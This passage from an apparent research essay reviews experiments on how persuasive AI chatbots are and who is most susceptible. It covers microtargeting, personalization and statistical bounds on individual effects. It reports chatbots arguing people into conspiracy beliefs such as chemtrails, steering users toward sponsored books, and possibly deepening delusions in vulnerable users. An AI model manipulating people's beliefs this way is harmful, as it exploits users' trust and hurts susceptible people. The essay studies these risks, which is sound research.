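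Such small effects can still hide large relative differences. Suppose an advertisement moves one party's supporters by 1.5 points and the other's by 0.5. The first group is three times as responsive, but the lines on the graph look almost parallel, and with the noise assumed in the earlier worked example, detecting the difference reliably would take about 50,000 people. If an AI conversation were ten times as persuasive and kept the same ratio, the groups would move 15 and 5 points. Evidence from advertisements therefore can't show whether people respond alike to chatbots, whose average effects are often around 10 points.

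### Liberals, conservatives and a chatbot

Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, looked at liberals and conservatives directly. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans chose one of seven positions on US support for Ukraine, from stopping all support to doing whatever it takes to win. Walter excluded people who chose the middle position. The rest talked with either a chatbot that argued for the middle position or one instructed to confirm their existing view. On average, the persuasive chatbot moved people 0.39 steps closer to the middle than the other one did.

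Walter reports that the chatbot was equally effective for liberals and conservatives, but the regression behind this claim doesn't test it. The regression has a term for political leaning (β₂ in the earlier notation) but no interaction between leaning and the persuasive chatbot (β₃), so it compares how much liberals and conservatives changed overall, including those whose chatbot agreed with them.

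The mean opinions Walter reports for each side allow a rough check. On average, liberals started above the middle of the scale and conservatives started below it.

| | Change after the persuasive chatbot | Change after the confirming chatbot | Net movement toward the middle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | −0.17 | +0.06 | 0.23 |
| Conservatives | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.09 |

Liberals appear to have moved more than twice as far, but the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it could easily be due to chance. These numbers are compatible with equal effects, and also with liberals being several times as responsive. (Both figures probably understate how far individuals moved, because a liberal who started below the middle and a liberal who started above it would move in opposite directions.)

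Even if the two groups responded equally on average, the people within them may not have. After talking with the persuasive chatbot, 62% of people gave the same answer as before and 33% had moved toward the middle, compared with 9% in the other group. Most of the average effect apparently came from about a quarter of the participants, who moved by one or more steps. The seven-option question exaggerates this pattern, since an opinion can shift by half a step without changing the answer. But some people at both ends of the scale moved three steps, and the chatbot should have caused almost no moves that large if it had shifted everyone's opinion by the same 0.39 steps.

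A later experiment points to a possible difference between political groups. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven models on two issues and found them substantially more persuasive when they argued for the Democratic position than for the Republican one. One explanation it lists is that conservatives are more susceptible. Others are that models argue better for Democratic positions, that the recruitment platform attracts unusual conservatives, or that the result is peculiar to the two issues. An experiment on many issues, with the more conservative option as the proposed change in half of them, could separate some of these explanations.

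### Tailoring as a test

Another way to test whether people differ in what persuades them is to tailor the message to each person, which in politics is called microtargeting. If the differences are large and predictable, tailored messages should be clearly more persuasive than a single message given to everyone.

A hypothetical campaign has two messages, one about cost and one about fairness, and an audience that is half young and half old. The table shows how many points each message moves each group.

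| | Cost message (young, old) | Fairness message (young, old) | Average with one message for all | Average with the best message for each group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone responds alike | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Groups respond to different messages | 8, 2 | 2, 8 | 5 | 8 |
| One group is easier to persuade | 8, 2 | 8, 2 | 5 | 5 |

Tailoring helps only when the groups respond to different messages. If young people are just easier to persuade, tailoring gains nothing, even when they move four times as far as old people. In that case, the campaign would do better to stop talking to old people and spend the time on young ones. So an experiment that finds no benefit from tailoring rules out the second row, but it can't distinguish the first from the third.

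### Advertisements and GPT-4

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found a benefit from tailoring ordinary political messages. They first tested a set of messages on one sample and used machine learning to predict which message would work best for each kind of person. They then randomly assigned new participants to receive the message chosen for people like them, the message that had worked best overall, or a random one. When all the messages were about the same policy, the tailored strategy outperformed the alternatives by an average of 70% or more, enough to turn a 3-point effect into one of about 5 points.

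That is a large relative gain, but it appeared mainly for one of the two policies. The gain was smaller in a second study, where the researchers used people's traits to choose which policy to discuss with them. MIT Sloan reports that combining ideology, age and moral values gave no further benefit, and David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting on one attribute worked as well as targeting on several. So people did differ in which messages persuaded them, but a campaign could exploit those differences without a detailed profile of each voter.

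Tappin and colleagues had measured which messages worked on whom, but early experiments with language models mostly left the model to guess this. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 people for demographic and political information and had GPT-4 write each person a message on one of four issues, with or without that information. The tailored messages moved people by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2. The difference wasn't significant (p = .226), and the p-value implies that the 95% interval for the benefit of tailoring runs from about −3.6 to 0.8 points. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, at least for single messages by that model.

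Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, reached a more alarming conclusion from debates with 820 participants. Each participant spent about ten minutes arguing for or against a proposition, such as whether the penny should stay in circulation, with either another participant or GPT-4. In some debates, the opponent was given the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

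People's odds of agreeing more with their opponent after a debate were 82% higher (95% interval 26% to 161%) when the opponent was GPT-4 with personal information about them than when it was a human without that information. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by only 21%, which wasn't significant (p = .31).

Testing whether personal information made GPT-4 more persuasive requires comparing GPT-4 with the information directly to GPT-4 without it. Concluding that it did because only one of the two results was significant would be the fallacy described earlier. Dividing the two odds ratios (1.82 / 1.21) gives about 1.5, which means that if 30% of people would move toward GPT-4 without the information, about 39% would move toward it with the information. But both odds ratios are imprecise, and the true ratio between them could plausibly be anything from 1, meaning no benefit, to more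 than 2. Human debaters gained no detectable benefit from the same information, and if anything did slightly worse with it.

Argyle and colleagues compared tailored and generic messages in two experiments in May 2024, one on immigration with 1,862 people and one on school education with 1,819. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's position, using either a generic message, a message based on the person's earlier survey answers, a six-turn argument, or a "motivational interview" that encouraged people to find their own reasons to change. Average effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 points, and the tailored message did about as well as the generic one.

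The researchers estimate that they could detect differences between these approaches of about 1.5 points or more. That is precise for the field, but 1.5 points is still about half of a typical effect in the experiments. If tailoring had raised the effect from 3 points to 4, they would probably have missed it.

Walter's second experiment, on immigration policy, had a similar result. People who read the same list of arguments moved 0.24 steps toward the middle on average. People who talked with a chatbot that knew their initial opinion and could respond to their individual concerns moved 0.14 steps, even though they felt that it addressed those concerns better. The difference between the two groups' final positions wasn't significant, and a conversation differs from a text in more ways than tailoring, but the experiment gives no sign that tailoring helped.

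The early experiments show how well GPT-4, a model from 2023, could use a short profile. Current models are much more capable and might make better guesses from the same information.

### The largest test of personalization

Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing conversations in their UK experiments, using models that included GPT-4.5 and Grok-3:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating of the issue and a written explanation of it.
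- They fine-tuned models on successful conversations that came with this information and nine further traits, including age, education, party, political knowledge, trust in AI and confidence in the initial opinion.
- They trained a reward model on over 56,000 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be, with or without the personal information. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked one.

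Hackenburg and colleagues pooled all the methods of personalization and found that personalization added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No method added more than 1 point in any of the studies. By comparison, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive, and the persuasive effects of two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

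The estimate is precise enough to show that personalization works, but that its effect in these experiments was small. The third method is especially informative because the reward model could learn from real changes of opinion, much as Tappin and colleagues did, so the method didn't rely on guesses about what would appeal to a 50-year-old Conservative. The model also had data on several of the traits that might predict persuadability. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results favor theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages.

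One reason the experiments may understate such differences is that the reward model had to choose between replies that the same model had written under the same instructions. If all 12 replies make nearly the same argument, knowing the listener well is of little use. The researchers expect that a reward model choosing between different persuasion strategies would do better, although they don't claim that this would increase the benefit of personal information in particular.

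The other reason is that a chatbot without a profile still responds to what the person writes. Someone who says they can't afford higher taxes will probably hear about taxes in the next reply. The experiment therefore measured how much a profile adds to the tailoring that happens in any conversation. Conversations in these studies were more persuasive than fixed messages by the same models, by 2.9 points for GPT-4o and 3.6 for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to the person, but some may come from longer exposure and more claims.

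### Differences between studies

More recent papers still describe the evidence on personalization as unsettled. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) calls it mixed, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's success in debates with the large studies that found little benefit. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests the findings conflict because researchers use personalization in different ways. A chatbot can signal that it has tailored a message to someone, give them feedback about themselves, or choose arguments that match their beliefs, and these methods might not work equally well.

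Such disagreement between studies is not evidence that people differ. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders from seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). But the results varied a lot, with an I² of 76%, meaning that an estimated 76% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance.

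I² can be high even when everyone responds identically to a given chatbot. If one chatbot moves everybody by 2 points and a better one in another study moves everybody by 10, the large difference between the studies comes entirely from the chatbots. I² can also be low when people differ enormously. Ten studies of the concentrated population described earlier, in which 10% of people move 50 points and the rest don't move, would all find an average effect of about 5 points, so their I² would be close to zero.

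The experiments in the meta-analysis differed in their AI models, their topics and whether people had a conversation or read a single message. Together these features accounted for 82% of the real variation between results. Hölbling and colleagues warn that this may be overfitting, because their statistical model estimates six coefficients from only 12 results. It also implies that GPT-3 models were more persuasive than GPT-4 once the other features are taken into account, which is hard to believe. Only one of the seven studies, by Salvi and colleagues, used personalization, so the meta-analysis can't explain why research on personalization conflicts.

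### Choosing whom to persuade

An influencer can also exploit differences between people by choosing whom to talk to, and the potential gains look larger than those from personalizing. In the UK experiments, the average effect was 9.4 points across all conversations, but 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. Talking only to them would produce about 60% more movement per conversation, compared with 5% more from personalizing. Hackenburg and colleagues found larger effects for the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training: 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who disagreed.

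Opponents also had more room to move on the scale, so their larger shift doesn't mean they were more open to argument. If half of the participants disagreed at first, the other half must have moved by only 3.6 points on average, and the difference in room could account for much of the gap between the two groups. An influencer who wants the largest shift in points should still look for opponents.

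Argyle and colleagues' results show the same distinction between choosing a message and choosing a listener. The researchers split participants by their initial opinions and found that some groups were easier to persuade than others whichever approach GPT-4 used, but within a group the approaches generally worked about equally well. This resembles the last row of the table about young and old people, where choosing the audience helps but tailoring the message doesn't. The exploratory finding that Canadians with more trust in AI changed their views more could be another example, if it holds up.

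Hackenburg and colleagues could test this much better than anyone has so far. Their experiments had a control group, and they recorded trust in AI, education and confidence in advance for tens of thousands of people. That sample should be large enough to detect differences of a point or two between large subgroups. Their main results compare models, instructions and training methods, and separate out people who initially disagreed, but don't break down the effects by trust, education or age.

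### Poor predictors and rare people

Most of the experiments on tailoring used demographics and political views, which may have little to do with what persuades someone. Argyle and colleagues suggest that some background information that is hard to obtain might matter more. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites an experiment in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones, so personality may be a better guide than age or party.

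Large differences in how easily people are persuaded look small when we compare people by a trait that predicts them poorly. Suppose a conversation's effects on individuals are normally distributed, with a mean of 9 points and a standard deviation of 12, and a trait correlates with them at .2. The half of the population highest in that trait would move by about 11 points on average. An influencer who knew everyone's individual effect could instead pick the half who are easiest to persuade, and they would move by almost 19 points on average.

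A small group of very persuadable people is even harder to find this way. Suppose 1% of the population moves 50 points further than everyone else, and these people are twice as common in the high-trust half as in the low-trust half. They would make up 1.33% of the high-trust half and 0.67% of the low-trust half, adding only a third of a point to the difference between the two subgroup effects. With the noise in the earlier worked example, reliably detecting that difference would take about 450,000 people, even if the most susceptible people were as likely as anyone else to take part. Researchers would therefore expect to see nearly parallel averages whether or not such a group exists.

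## Can these experiments show how far the most susceptible people move?

Experiments with one conversation per person mostly can't show how far the most susceptible people move. Their results set limits, but these are wide enough to fit both a population where everyone shifts a little and one where a few people shift enormously. Talking to the same people several times would narrow the limits a lot. One large set of AI persuasion experiments did that, but its main analysis doesn't use the data for this purpose.

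An experiment produces two separate lists of final ratings, one from people who had the persuasive conversation and one from people who didn't. As Du and Li (2026) explain in *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects*, the data show how ratings are distributed under each condition, but not how the two lists pair up. Suppose the control group's ratings are 20, 50 and 80, and the persuasion group's are 30, 60 and 90. Everyone may have moved up 10 points, or the person who would have answered 20 may have answered 90 while the other two dropped 20 points each. The average effect is 10 points however the ratings are paired, but the spread of individual effects depends on the pairing.

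### Won over and driven away

The simplest case is a yes/no question. Suppose 20% of the control group and 30% of the persuasion group support a policy. Then the share of people the conversation won over must be 10 percentage points larger than the share it drove away. It could drive away at most the 20% who would have supported the policy without it, so it won over at most 30%.

| Driven away | Won over | Share of would-be non-supporters won over |
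| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% | 10 / 80 = 12.5% |
| 10% | 20% | 20 / 80 = 25% |
| 20% | 30% | 30 / 80 = 37.5% |

The last column is the persuasion rate. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) shows that if persuasion never backfires, this rate equals the average effect divided by the share of people who would otherwise disagree. Here, the rate would be 12.5%. If persuasion can backfire, 12.5% is only the lowest possible value, as *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025) notes.

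Jun and Lee's main example is Fox News, where the assumption means that watching the channel doesn't stop anyone from voting Republican who otherwise would have. The assumption is probably close to true for a chatbot, but not quite true. A pushy or weak argument can put off someone who already agreed, and this can happen even when overall support rises.

*Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) calls a related measure the reverse persuasion rate. It is the share of people who agree after persuasion but wouldn't have agreed without it. If persuasion didn't backfire on anyone, the rate in the example is 10 out of 30, or one in three.

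AI researchers sometimes use "persuasion rate" differently. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), it is the share of people who chose a sponsored book, which ranged from 22.4% to 61.1% between conditions. Someone choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. If people would have chosen sponsored books at that rate without persuasion, and the persuasion put nobody off a sponsored book they would otherwise have chosen, the highest figure corresponds to a persuasion rate of about 51% in Jun and Lee's sense.

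Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert human persuaders. They report that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with various kinds of human persuader. This is good evidence that AI converted more opponents than the human persuaders did. But AI didn't necessarily convert all of the 48%, because some opponents would have crossed the midpoint after any conversation.

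### How spread out are the individual effects?

On a rating scale, the range of possibilities is even wider. Suppose final ratings average 50 in the control group, with a standard deviation of 20, and 60 in the persuasion group, with a standard deviation of 22. The average effect is 10 points. The standard deviation of the individual effects is

√(20² + 22² − 2 × ρ × 20 × 22)

where ρ is the correlation between the two ratings that the same person would give under the two conditions. Nobody can measure ρ directly.

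| ρ | Standard deviation of individual effects |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 21 |
| 0 | 30 |
| −1 | 42 |

The low extreme occurs if persuasion leaves everyone in the same order, from least to most supportive. The high extreme occurs if it reverses that order, so that the strongest opponents become the strongest supporters. *Sharp Bounds in the Latent Index Selection Model* (2020) describes how researchers use these two cases as limits. The lower limit isn't zero because the two groups have different spreads, which couldn't happen if everyone moved exactly 10 points.

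A complete reversal is absurd, and starting ratings help rule it out. *Bounds on Distributional Treatment Effect Parameters using Panel Data* (2020) applies this idea to job losses by comparing only people with the same earlier outcome. If starting ratings correlate at .85 with final ratings in both groups, the upper limit falls from 42 to about 22. The effects could still be anything from nearly uniform to enormously different from person to person.

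### Limits on the number of people who move far

A standard deviation doesn't show how many people are in the tail. Researchers put limits on that number using a method that Fan and Park introduced to this kind of problem in 2010. Suppose 60% of the control group ends at 40 or below, but only 25% of the persuasion group ends at 70 or below. Then at least 35% of people (60% minus 25%) would end at 40 or below without persuasion but above 70 with it, a difference of more than 30 points. The method checks every pair of cut-offs 30 points apart and keeps the highest minimum it finds. The same logic in the other direction gives a maximum.

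If ratings follow a bell curve and average 50 and 60, as in the earlier example, the share of people who moved more than 30 points could be anything from 0% to 63%. Taking starting ratings into account lowers the maximum to about 37%. The ranges from real experiments are similarly wide. In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026), an experiment on loan repayment, the share of borrowers who benefited could be anywhere from 28% to 96%.

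The limits are this wide because they allow for every possible pairing of the two lists. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) points out that this includes cases where people who would do well without the treatment do badly with it. Each limit also holds for only one threshold at a time, so the pairing that puts the most people above 30 points may not be the one that puts the most above 50. Fan and Park's formulas assume a continuous scale, but persuasion ratings are usually whole numbers that cluster at 0, 50 and 100. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) warns that one of the original limits may be wrong when the scale isn't continuous, so researchers should use the corrected formulas in *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (2024).

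### Percentiles are not people

The gaps between the two lists at each percentile, which statisticians call quantile effects, can be misleading if treated as effects on different kinds of people. Take the concentrated population from the beginning, where 10% of people move 50 points and the rest don't move. Suppose its ratings would be spread evenly from 0 to 100 without persuasion, and the people who move are spread evenly over the lower half.

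| Percentile | Control rating | Persuasion rating | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20th | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 40th | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| 60th | 60 | 67 | 7 |
| 80th | 80 | 83 | 3 |

Nobody moved 10 points, even though the gaps suggest that moderate opponents shifted by up to 10 points and that everyone shifted a little. The people who moved jumped past those who didn't, so the person at the 40th percentile of one list isn't the person at the 40th percentile of the other. To read the gaps as individual effects, we have to assume that persuasion never changes anyone's place in the order, which is called rank invariance. The pawnshop experiment needed this assumption to turn its range of 28% to 96% into a single curve. The assumption seems especially doubtful for persuasion, since a susceptible person is more or less by definition someone who overtakes stubborn people who started in the same place.

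Quantile effects are still useful for questions about the population, such as whether a conversation increases the number of people with extreme views.

A larger sample wouldn't solve the problem. Du and Li describe a test of how many people had large effects. To test the claim that at most 50 people in the persuasion group moved more than 10 points, it works like this:

1. Take the 50 highest final ratings in the persuasion group and move them to the very bottom, as if persuasion had carried those people any distance at all.
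2. Subtract 10 points from everyone else's rating in that group.
3. Compare the result with the control group. If the persuasion group's ratings are still higher than chance would explain, reject the claim.

The first two steps resolve every uncertainty in the claim's favor, so a rejection is convincing. Du and Li prove that in large samples the test is at least as informative as the best possible limits from the two lists alone. For the concentrated population, those limits would show that about 10% of people moved, but they could not show that anyone moved more than 10 points, because the same two lists could come from a population where nobody moved that far.

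### Counting large changes

As described earlier, people's ratings change even when nobody is trying to persuade them. So even with starting ratings, researchers can't tell how many people were strongly persuaded just by counting those whose ratings changed a lot.

In Costello and colleagues' first experiment on conspiracy theories, 16% of people moved at least 40 points toward the model's side when it argued against a theory, compared with 7% when it promoted one. The average effects were similar (about 12 and 14 points). They interpret this to mean that promotion convinced many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to abandon one more fully. Debunking also produced more large changes than promotion in their fourth experiment, which used newer models.

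The experiments had no control group because earlier studies had found essentially no change in belief among people who discussed an unrelated topic. That is a good reason to trust the average changes, but not the counts of people whose beliefs changed. Many people's beliefs may rise or fall, some by a lot, and still average out to no change.

Random variation can also combine with an ordinary persuasion effect to produce large changes. The table shows how many people would move at least 40 points if the conversation affected everyone identically and the random variation followed a bell curve.

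| Standard deviation of the wobble | No persuasion | Everyone persuaded by 12 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 15 points | 0.4% | 3% |
| 20 points | 2% | 8% |

In the bottom row, subtracting the control group's 2% would leave 6% of people who seem highly susceptible, even though everyone is equally susceptible. Chance had already moved these people most of the way to the threshold, and the conversation pushed them over it. The choice of participants may add to the chance movement in ratings, because Costello and colleagues only accepted people who rated their belief between 25 and 75, and anyone whose usual rating is more extreme will tend to drift back to it.

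The gap between debunking and promotion is partly due to more participants having room to fall than to rise. They started at an average of 55, with a standard deviation of about 11, so roughly nine in ten could fall by 40 points but only two thirds could rise by that much. The gap is smaller among people with enough room, of whom about 18% moved that far with debunking and 10% with promotion.

The spread of belief changes is better evidence that debunking affected people unequally. The reported confidence intervals imply that these changes had a standard deviation of about 24 points after debunking and 17 after promotion. If the wobble in ratings was the same in both groups and unrelated to persuasion, it can't explain the extra spread. The effects of debunking on individuals would then need a standard deviation of at least 16 points, which is more than the average effect. Part of the difference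 may again come from the ceiling, which compresses the ratings of people who move up, so I would treat 16 as a rough indication.

One participant's ratings show how hard single cases are to interpret. This person's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after a model argued for it, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the first. These swings could reflect extreme susceptibility to argument or a habit of agreeing with whoever spoke last.

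*Just the Facts* (2026) provides the missing comparison. In its second study, some people discussed firefighters, the American medical system, or cats versus dogs, then rated their conspiracy belief again. The spread of their changes shows how much ratings vary without persuasion. For example, if changes have a standard deviation of 15 points in a control group and 18 in a persuasion group, and this background variation is unrelated to how much persuasion moves each person, individual effects have a standard deviation of √(18² − 15²), or about 10 points. Without that assumption, the standard deviation of individual effects could be anywhere from 3 to 33 points.

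### The most movable quarter

Costello and colleagues also fitted a causal forest to all four experiments together to estimate each person's "swing", the expected gap in belief between hearing the case for a theory and hearing the case against it. The swing was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 points in the most movable quarter, and a test for systematic differences was significant (p < .001).

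The forest also included which experiment people took part in and which model they talked to, so this estimate may reflect more than people's susceptibility. The two average effects added up to a swing of 15.5 points when GPT-4o had to keep to accurate claims, and about 40 points for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4. People who talked with those three models made up roughly a quarter of the pooled sample, so the most movable quarter may consist largely of people who happened to get a more persuasive chatbot.

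The results for individual traits are less exposed to this problem. The swing was 5.4 points larger for each standard deviation of trust in AI within each experiment, or about 2.7 points in each direction. It was smaller among frequent users of AI (by 4.2 points) and slightly smaller among people with more education (by 1.6 points, p = .042). Political views and age made no reliable difference. The analysis was exploratory, but it drew on over four times as many people as the Canadian forest in which trust ranked first. It is now the best evidence that people who trust AI are easier to persuade. It also suggests that trusting AI and using it often can be linked to persuadability in opposite directions.

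### Several conversations per person

To find susceptible people without relying on traits, researchers need to see whether the same people move far again and again. A suitable experiment would have each person rate six topics, discuss a random three of them with a persuasive model, and then rate all six again. The other three are control items, which show how much that person's ratings change anyway. The researchers could then fit this model to the changes, counting movement toward the AI's side as positive:

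change = aᵢ + (b + sᵢ) × T + noise

T is 1 for topics the person discussed and 0 for the rest, and b is the average effect. aᵢ captures a person's habits with the slider, such as always drifting upward. sᵢ is stable susceptibility, or how much further than average persuasion moves this person. Someone who moves 15, 20 and 10 points on the discussed topics and hardly at all on the others probably has a high sᵢ. Someone who moves 45, 0 and 0 has the same average, but that looks more like a fluke or an unusually good argument on one topic.

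Suppose stable susceptibility has a standard deviation of 6 points and each measured change has noise of 15 points. An experiment with 1,000 people would typically estimate that standard deviation with a 95% interval of about 4 to 7 points. It would estimate any one person's susceptibility much less accurately. If someone seemed to move 30 points more than average, the best guess would be that their true susceptibility is only about 6 points above average.

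Even a precise standard deviation doesn't show how far the most susceptible people move. It could be 6 points because susceptibility follows a bell curve, or because 2% of people move 43 points further than everyone else. To tell these apart, researchers could invite back the 5% of people who seemed most susceptible and give them new conversations and new control items. If the average effect across everyone is 10 points, the effect in this second round should be about 15 points for the bell curve and 25 for the small, highly susceptible group. Luck in the first round can't inflate these figures, because the second round uses new ratings.

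This design has its own weaknesses. It treats topic-specific susceptibility as noise, although a developer or a fraudster might need to persuade people on only one topic. Earlier conversations may change how people respond to later ones. Control topics also have to be unrelated to the topics discussed, because Costello and colleagues found that arguing about one conspiracy theory shifted belief in others.

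Some existing studies come close. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 questions and discuss five of them, so asking some of the other 25 again would have provided control items. The Italian participants in the project by Carrillo and colleagues had four conversations each, all with a model that challenged them, so aᵢ and sᵢ can't be separated. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people's relationships with a personalized chatbot over several sessions and reported how much the rate of change in closeness varied between people (a variance of 0.12, or a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per session), along with the standard error of that variance. Persuasion researchers could follow this example and publish the same numbers for sᵢ.

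### Four conversations each

The most promising dataset so far comes from the contest between AI and expert persuaders, in which Hackenburg and colleagues analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The fundraising study allowed only one conversation per person, but the three studies on political attitudes had 16,088 conversations with 4,055 people, or about four each. Within each study, people discussed a different issue in every conversation and were randomly assigned each time to talk with an AI, a human persuader or a chatbot discussing something neutral.

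The main analysis includes a term for each person, equivalent to aᵢ, which lets some people give higher final ratings than others regardless of which conversation they had. It has no equivalent of sᵢ, so it estimates one average effect for AI, and the main results don't show how much that effect varies from person to person.

Within most groups of human persuaders in these experiments, skill differed very little, with a pooled standard deviation of about 0.7 points. That number measures differences among the persuaders, so it isn't evidence that the people they tried to persuade all respond alike.

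The researchers also tested whether 14 traits of the people being persuaded predicted AI's advantage over humans. Starting attitude and knowledge of the issue clearly did. The advantage was 7.0 points for people with relatively little knowledge and 5.4 for people with more. This doesn't show that AI persuaded less knowledgeable people more, because its advantage would also be larger if humans persuaded them less.

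A follow-up survey five to ten months later has the same limitation. AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered again. That drop could mean that everyone kept about a seventh of their original shift, or that one person in seven kept all of it and the rest kept none. The second possibility is far more troubling for anyone worried about a susceptible minority.

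The ratings are public, so other researchers could add the missing term. If everyone had four conversations, about 38% of people would have had at least one neutral conversation to compare with their others, judging by the mix of conversations in the first two studies. A rough calculation suggests this is enough to detect a standard deviation in stable susceptibility of about 5 points, if ratings are about as noisy as in the example above. The follow-up ratings could then show whether the people who moved furthest were also the ones who stayed there.

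## Which susceptible people are missing from the studies?

Most AI persuasion experiments miss people who never join online panels, people who drop out partway and nearly everyone in very rare groups. If those people are unusually easy to sway, the studies understate how much the most susceptible people change their minds. But experiments pay participants to listen to arguments that most people would ignore, so they probably overstate how much AI persuasion happens in everyday life.

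### From invitation to analysis

A sample can shrink considerably, as one did in the four-week Italian study by Carrillo and colleagues. In that study, people with more trust in language models reported more opinion change.

| Stage | People | Who may be missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invitation through an online panel | 2,545 | Under-18s, over-69s and people who don't join panels |
| Finished all four conversations | 814 | People who declined, were too busy or unwell, disliked writing or disliked the chatbot |
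| Passed quality control | 770 | People who answered carelessly, and perhaps some who struggled with the task |

The researchers wanted the invited group to represent Italian adults, but the analysis included only 30% of the people invited. Some of the 1,731 people who didn't finish presumably never started, while others left after a conversation or two. Finishing took some effort because participants had to write at least 50 words at both the start and the end of each weekly session.

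This could either remove the most susceptible people or keep them. Someone in the middle of a personal crisis is unlikely to complete four weeks of writing tasks. But people who distrust AI may turn down a study about chatbots, and agreeable people may find it harder to quit. If 5% of the people invited were highly susceptible, they would make up 2.6% of the finishers if they were half as likely as others to finish, and 9.5% if they were twice as likely.

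Quality checks may also exclude susceptible people. Carrillo and colleagues flagged participants who sent the same text three or more times, because they may not have been trying. But the website suggested replies in the first three rounds, such as "Are you sure about what you wrote?", and a hesitant person might have kept using one. The flag didn't automatically exclude anyone, since the researchers also used it as a predictor in their models. Other studies test whether people are paying attention or can write. The large UK experiments began with a short writing test, which would exclude people who struggle with written language. They might be easier to mislead, or they might take in too little of a long written argument for it to affect them.

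Eligibility rules also exclude some people. The experiments in which a chatbot argued for or against conspiracy theories included only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 out of 100, so they can't show how a chatbot affects committed believers.

People who drop out after the conversation cause a different problem, because the conversation may be why they left. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) reports a first experiment with 5,198 participants, 3,412 of whom answered again five weeks later. A chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition moved people by 0.36 points on a five-point scale at first and by 0.21 points at the follow-up, but the second figure covers only the two thirds who came back.

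Researchers can check whether this kind of dropout distorts a comparison. In the contest between AI and expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people returned at similar rates after talking with an AI or a human in the three studies on political attitudes. AI's advantage also remained when they gave more weight to people who resembled those who had left, and when they allowed for how far the missing answers could change the result. These checks make the difference between AI and humans more believable. They provide much less evidence about the people who react most strongly, because a few of them could leave every group without making the return rates differ.

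### One person in a thousand

Suppose one person in 1,000 is extremely susceptible, and recruitment is perfectly random. The chance that a sample of 1,000 includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

Half the sample usually goes into the control group, so the chance that at least one of these people has the persuasive conversation is only about 39%. Raising that chance to 95% would require about 3,000 people in the persuasion group.

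Including such a person doesn't mean that researchers would notice. If a conversation moves people in this group by 50 points and nobody else at all, the average effect is

0.001 × 50 = 0.05 points

With the noise in the earlier worked example, reliably detecting an average effect that small would take about 5 million people. Looking through individual ratings wouldn't help much, because random variation alone can shift the ratings of several people in every 1,000 by 40 points or more, and the one person the chatbot really changed would look much like them.

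Enlarging the sample is therefore a poor way to study a rare group. The 76,977 people in the UK experiments would have included about 77 members of this group, but they would have added only 0.05 points to the average. If researchers could recognize these people in advance, an experiment with ten of them, five in each condition, would probably be enough to detect a 50-point effect.

Finding those ten would mean screening about 10,000 people with a question or test that identifies them, and nobody has one. Researchers who suspect that chatbots can deepen delusions also can't ethically recruit people with delusions and have a chatbot agree with them.

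### Severe cases in real conversations

AI companies can look for rare cases among far more people than any experiment could recruit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show signs of serious distress or unhealthy attachment in a given week. The last column shows how many people that would be among 800 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's audience at the time.

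| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Number of users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

(The message figure for suicide also counts implicit signs of suicidal thoughts, while the user figure counts only explicit signs of planning or intent.)

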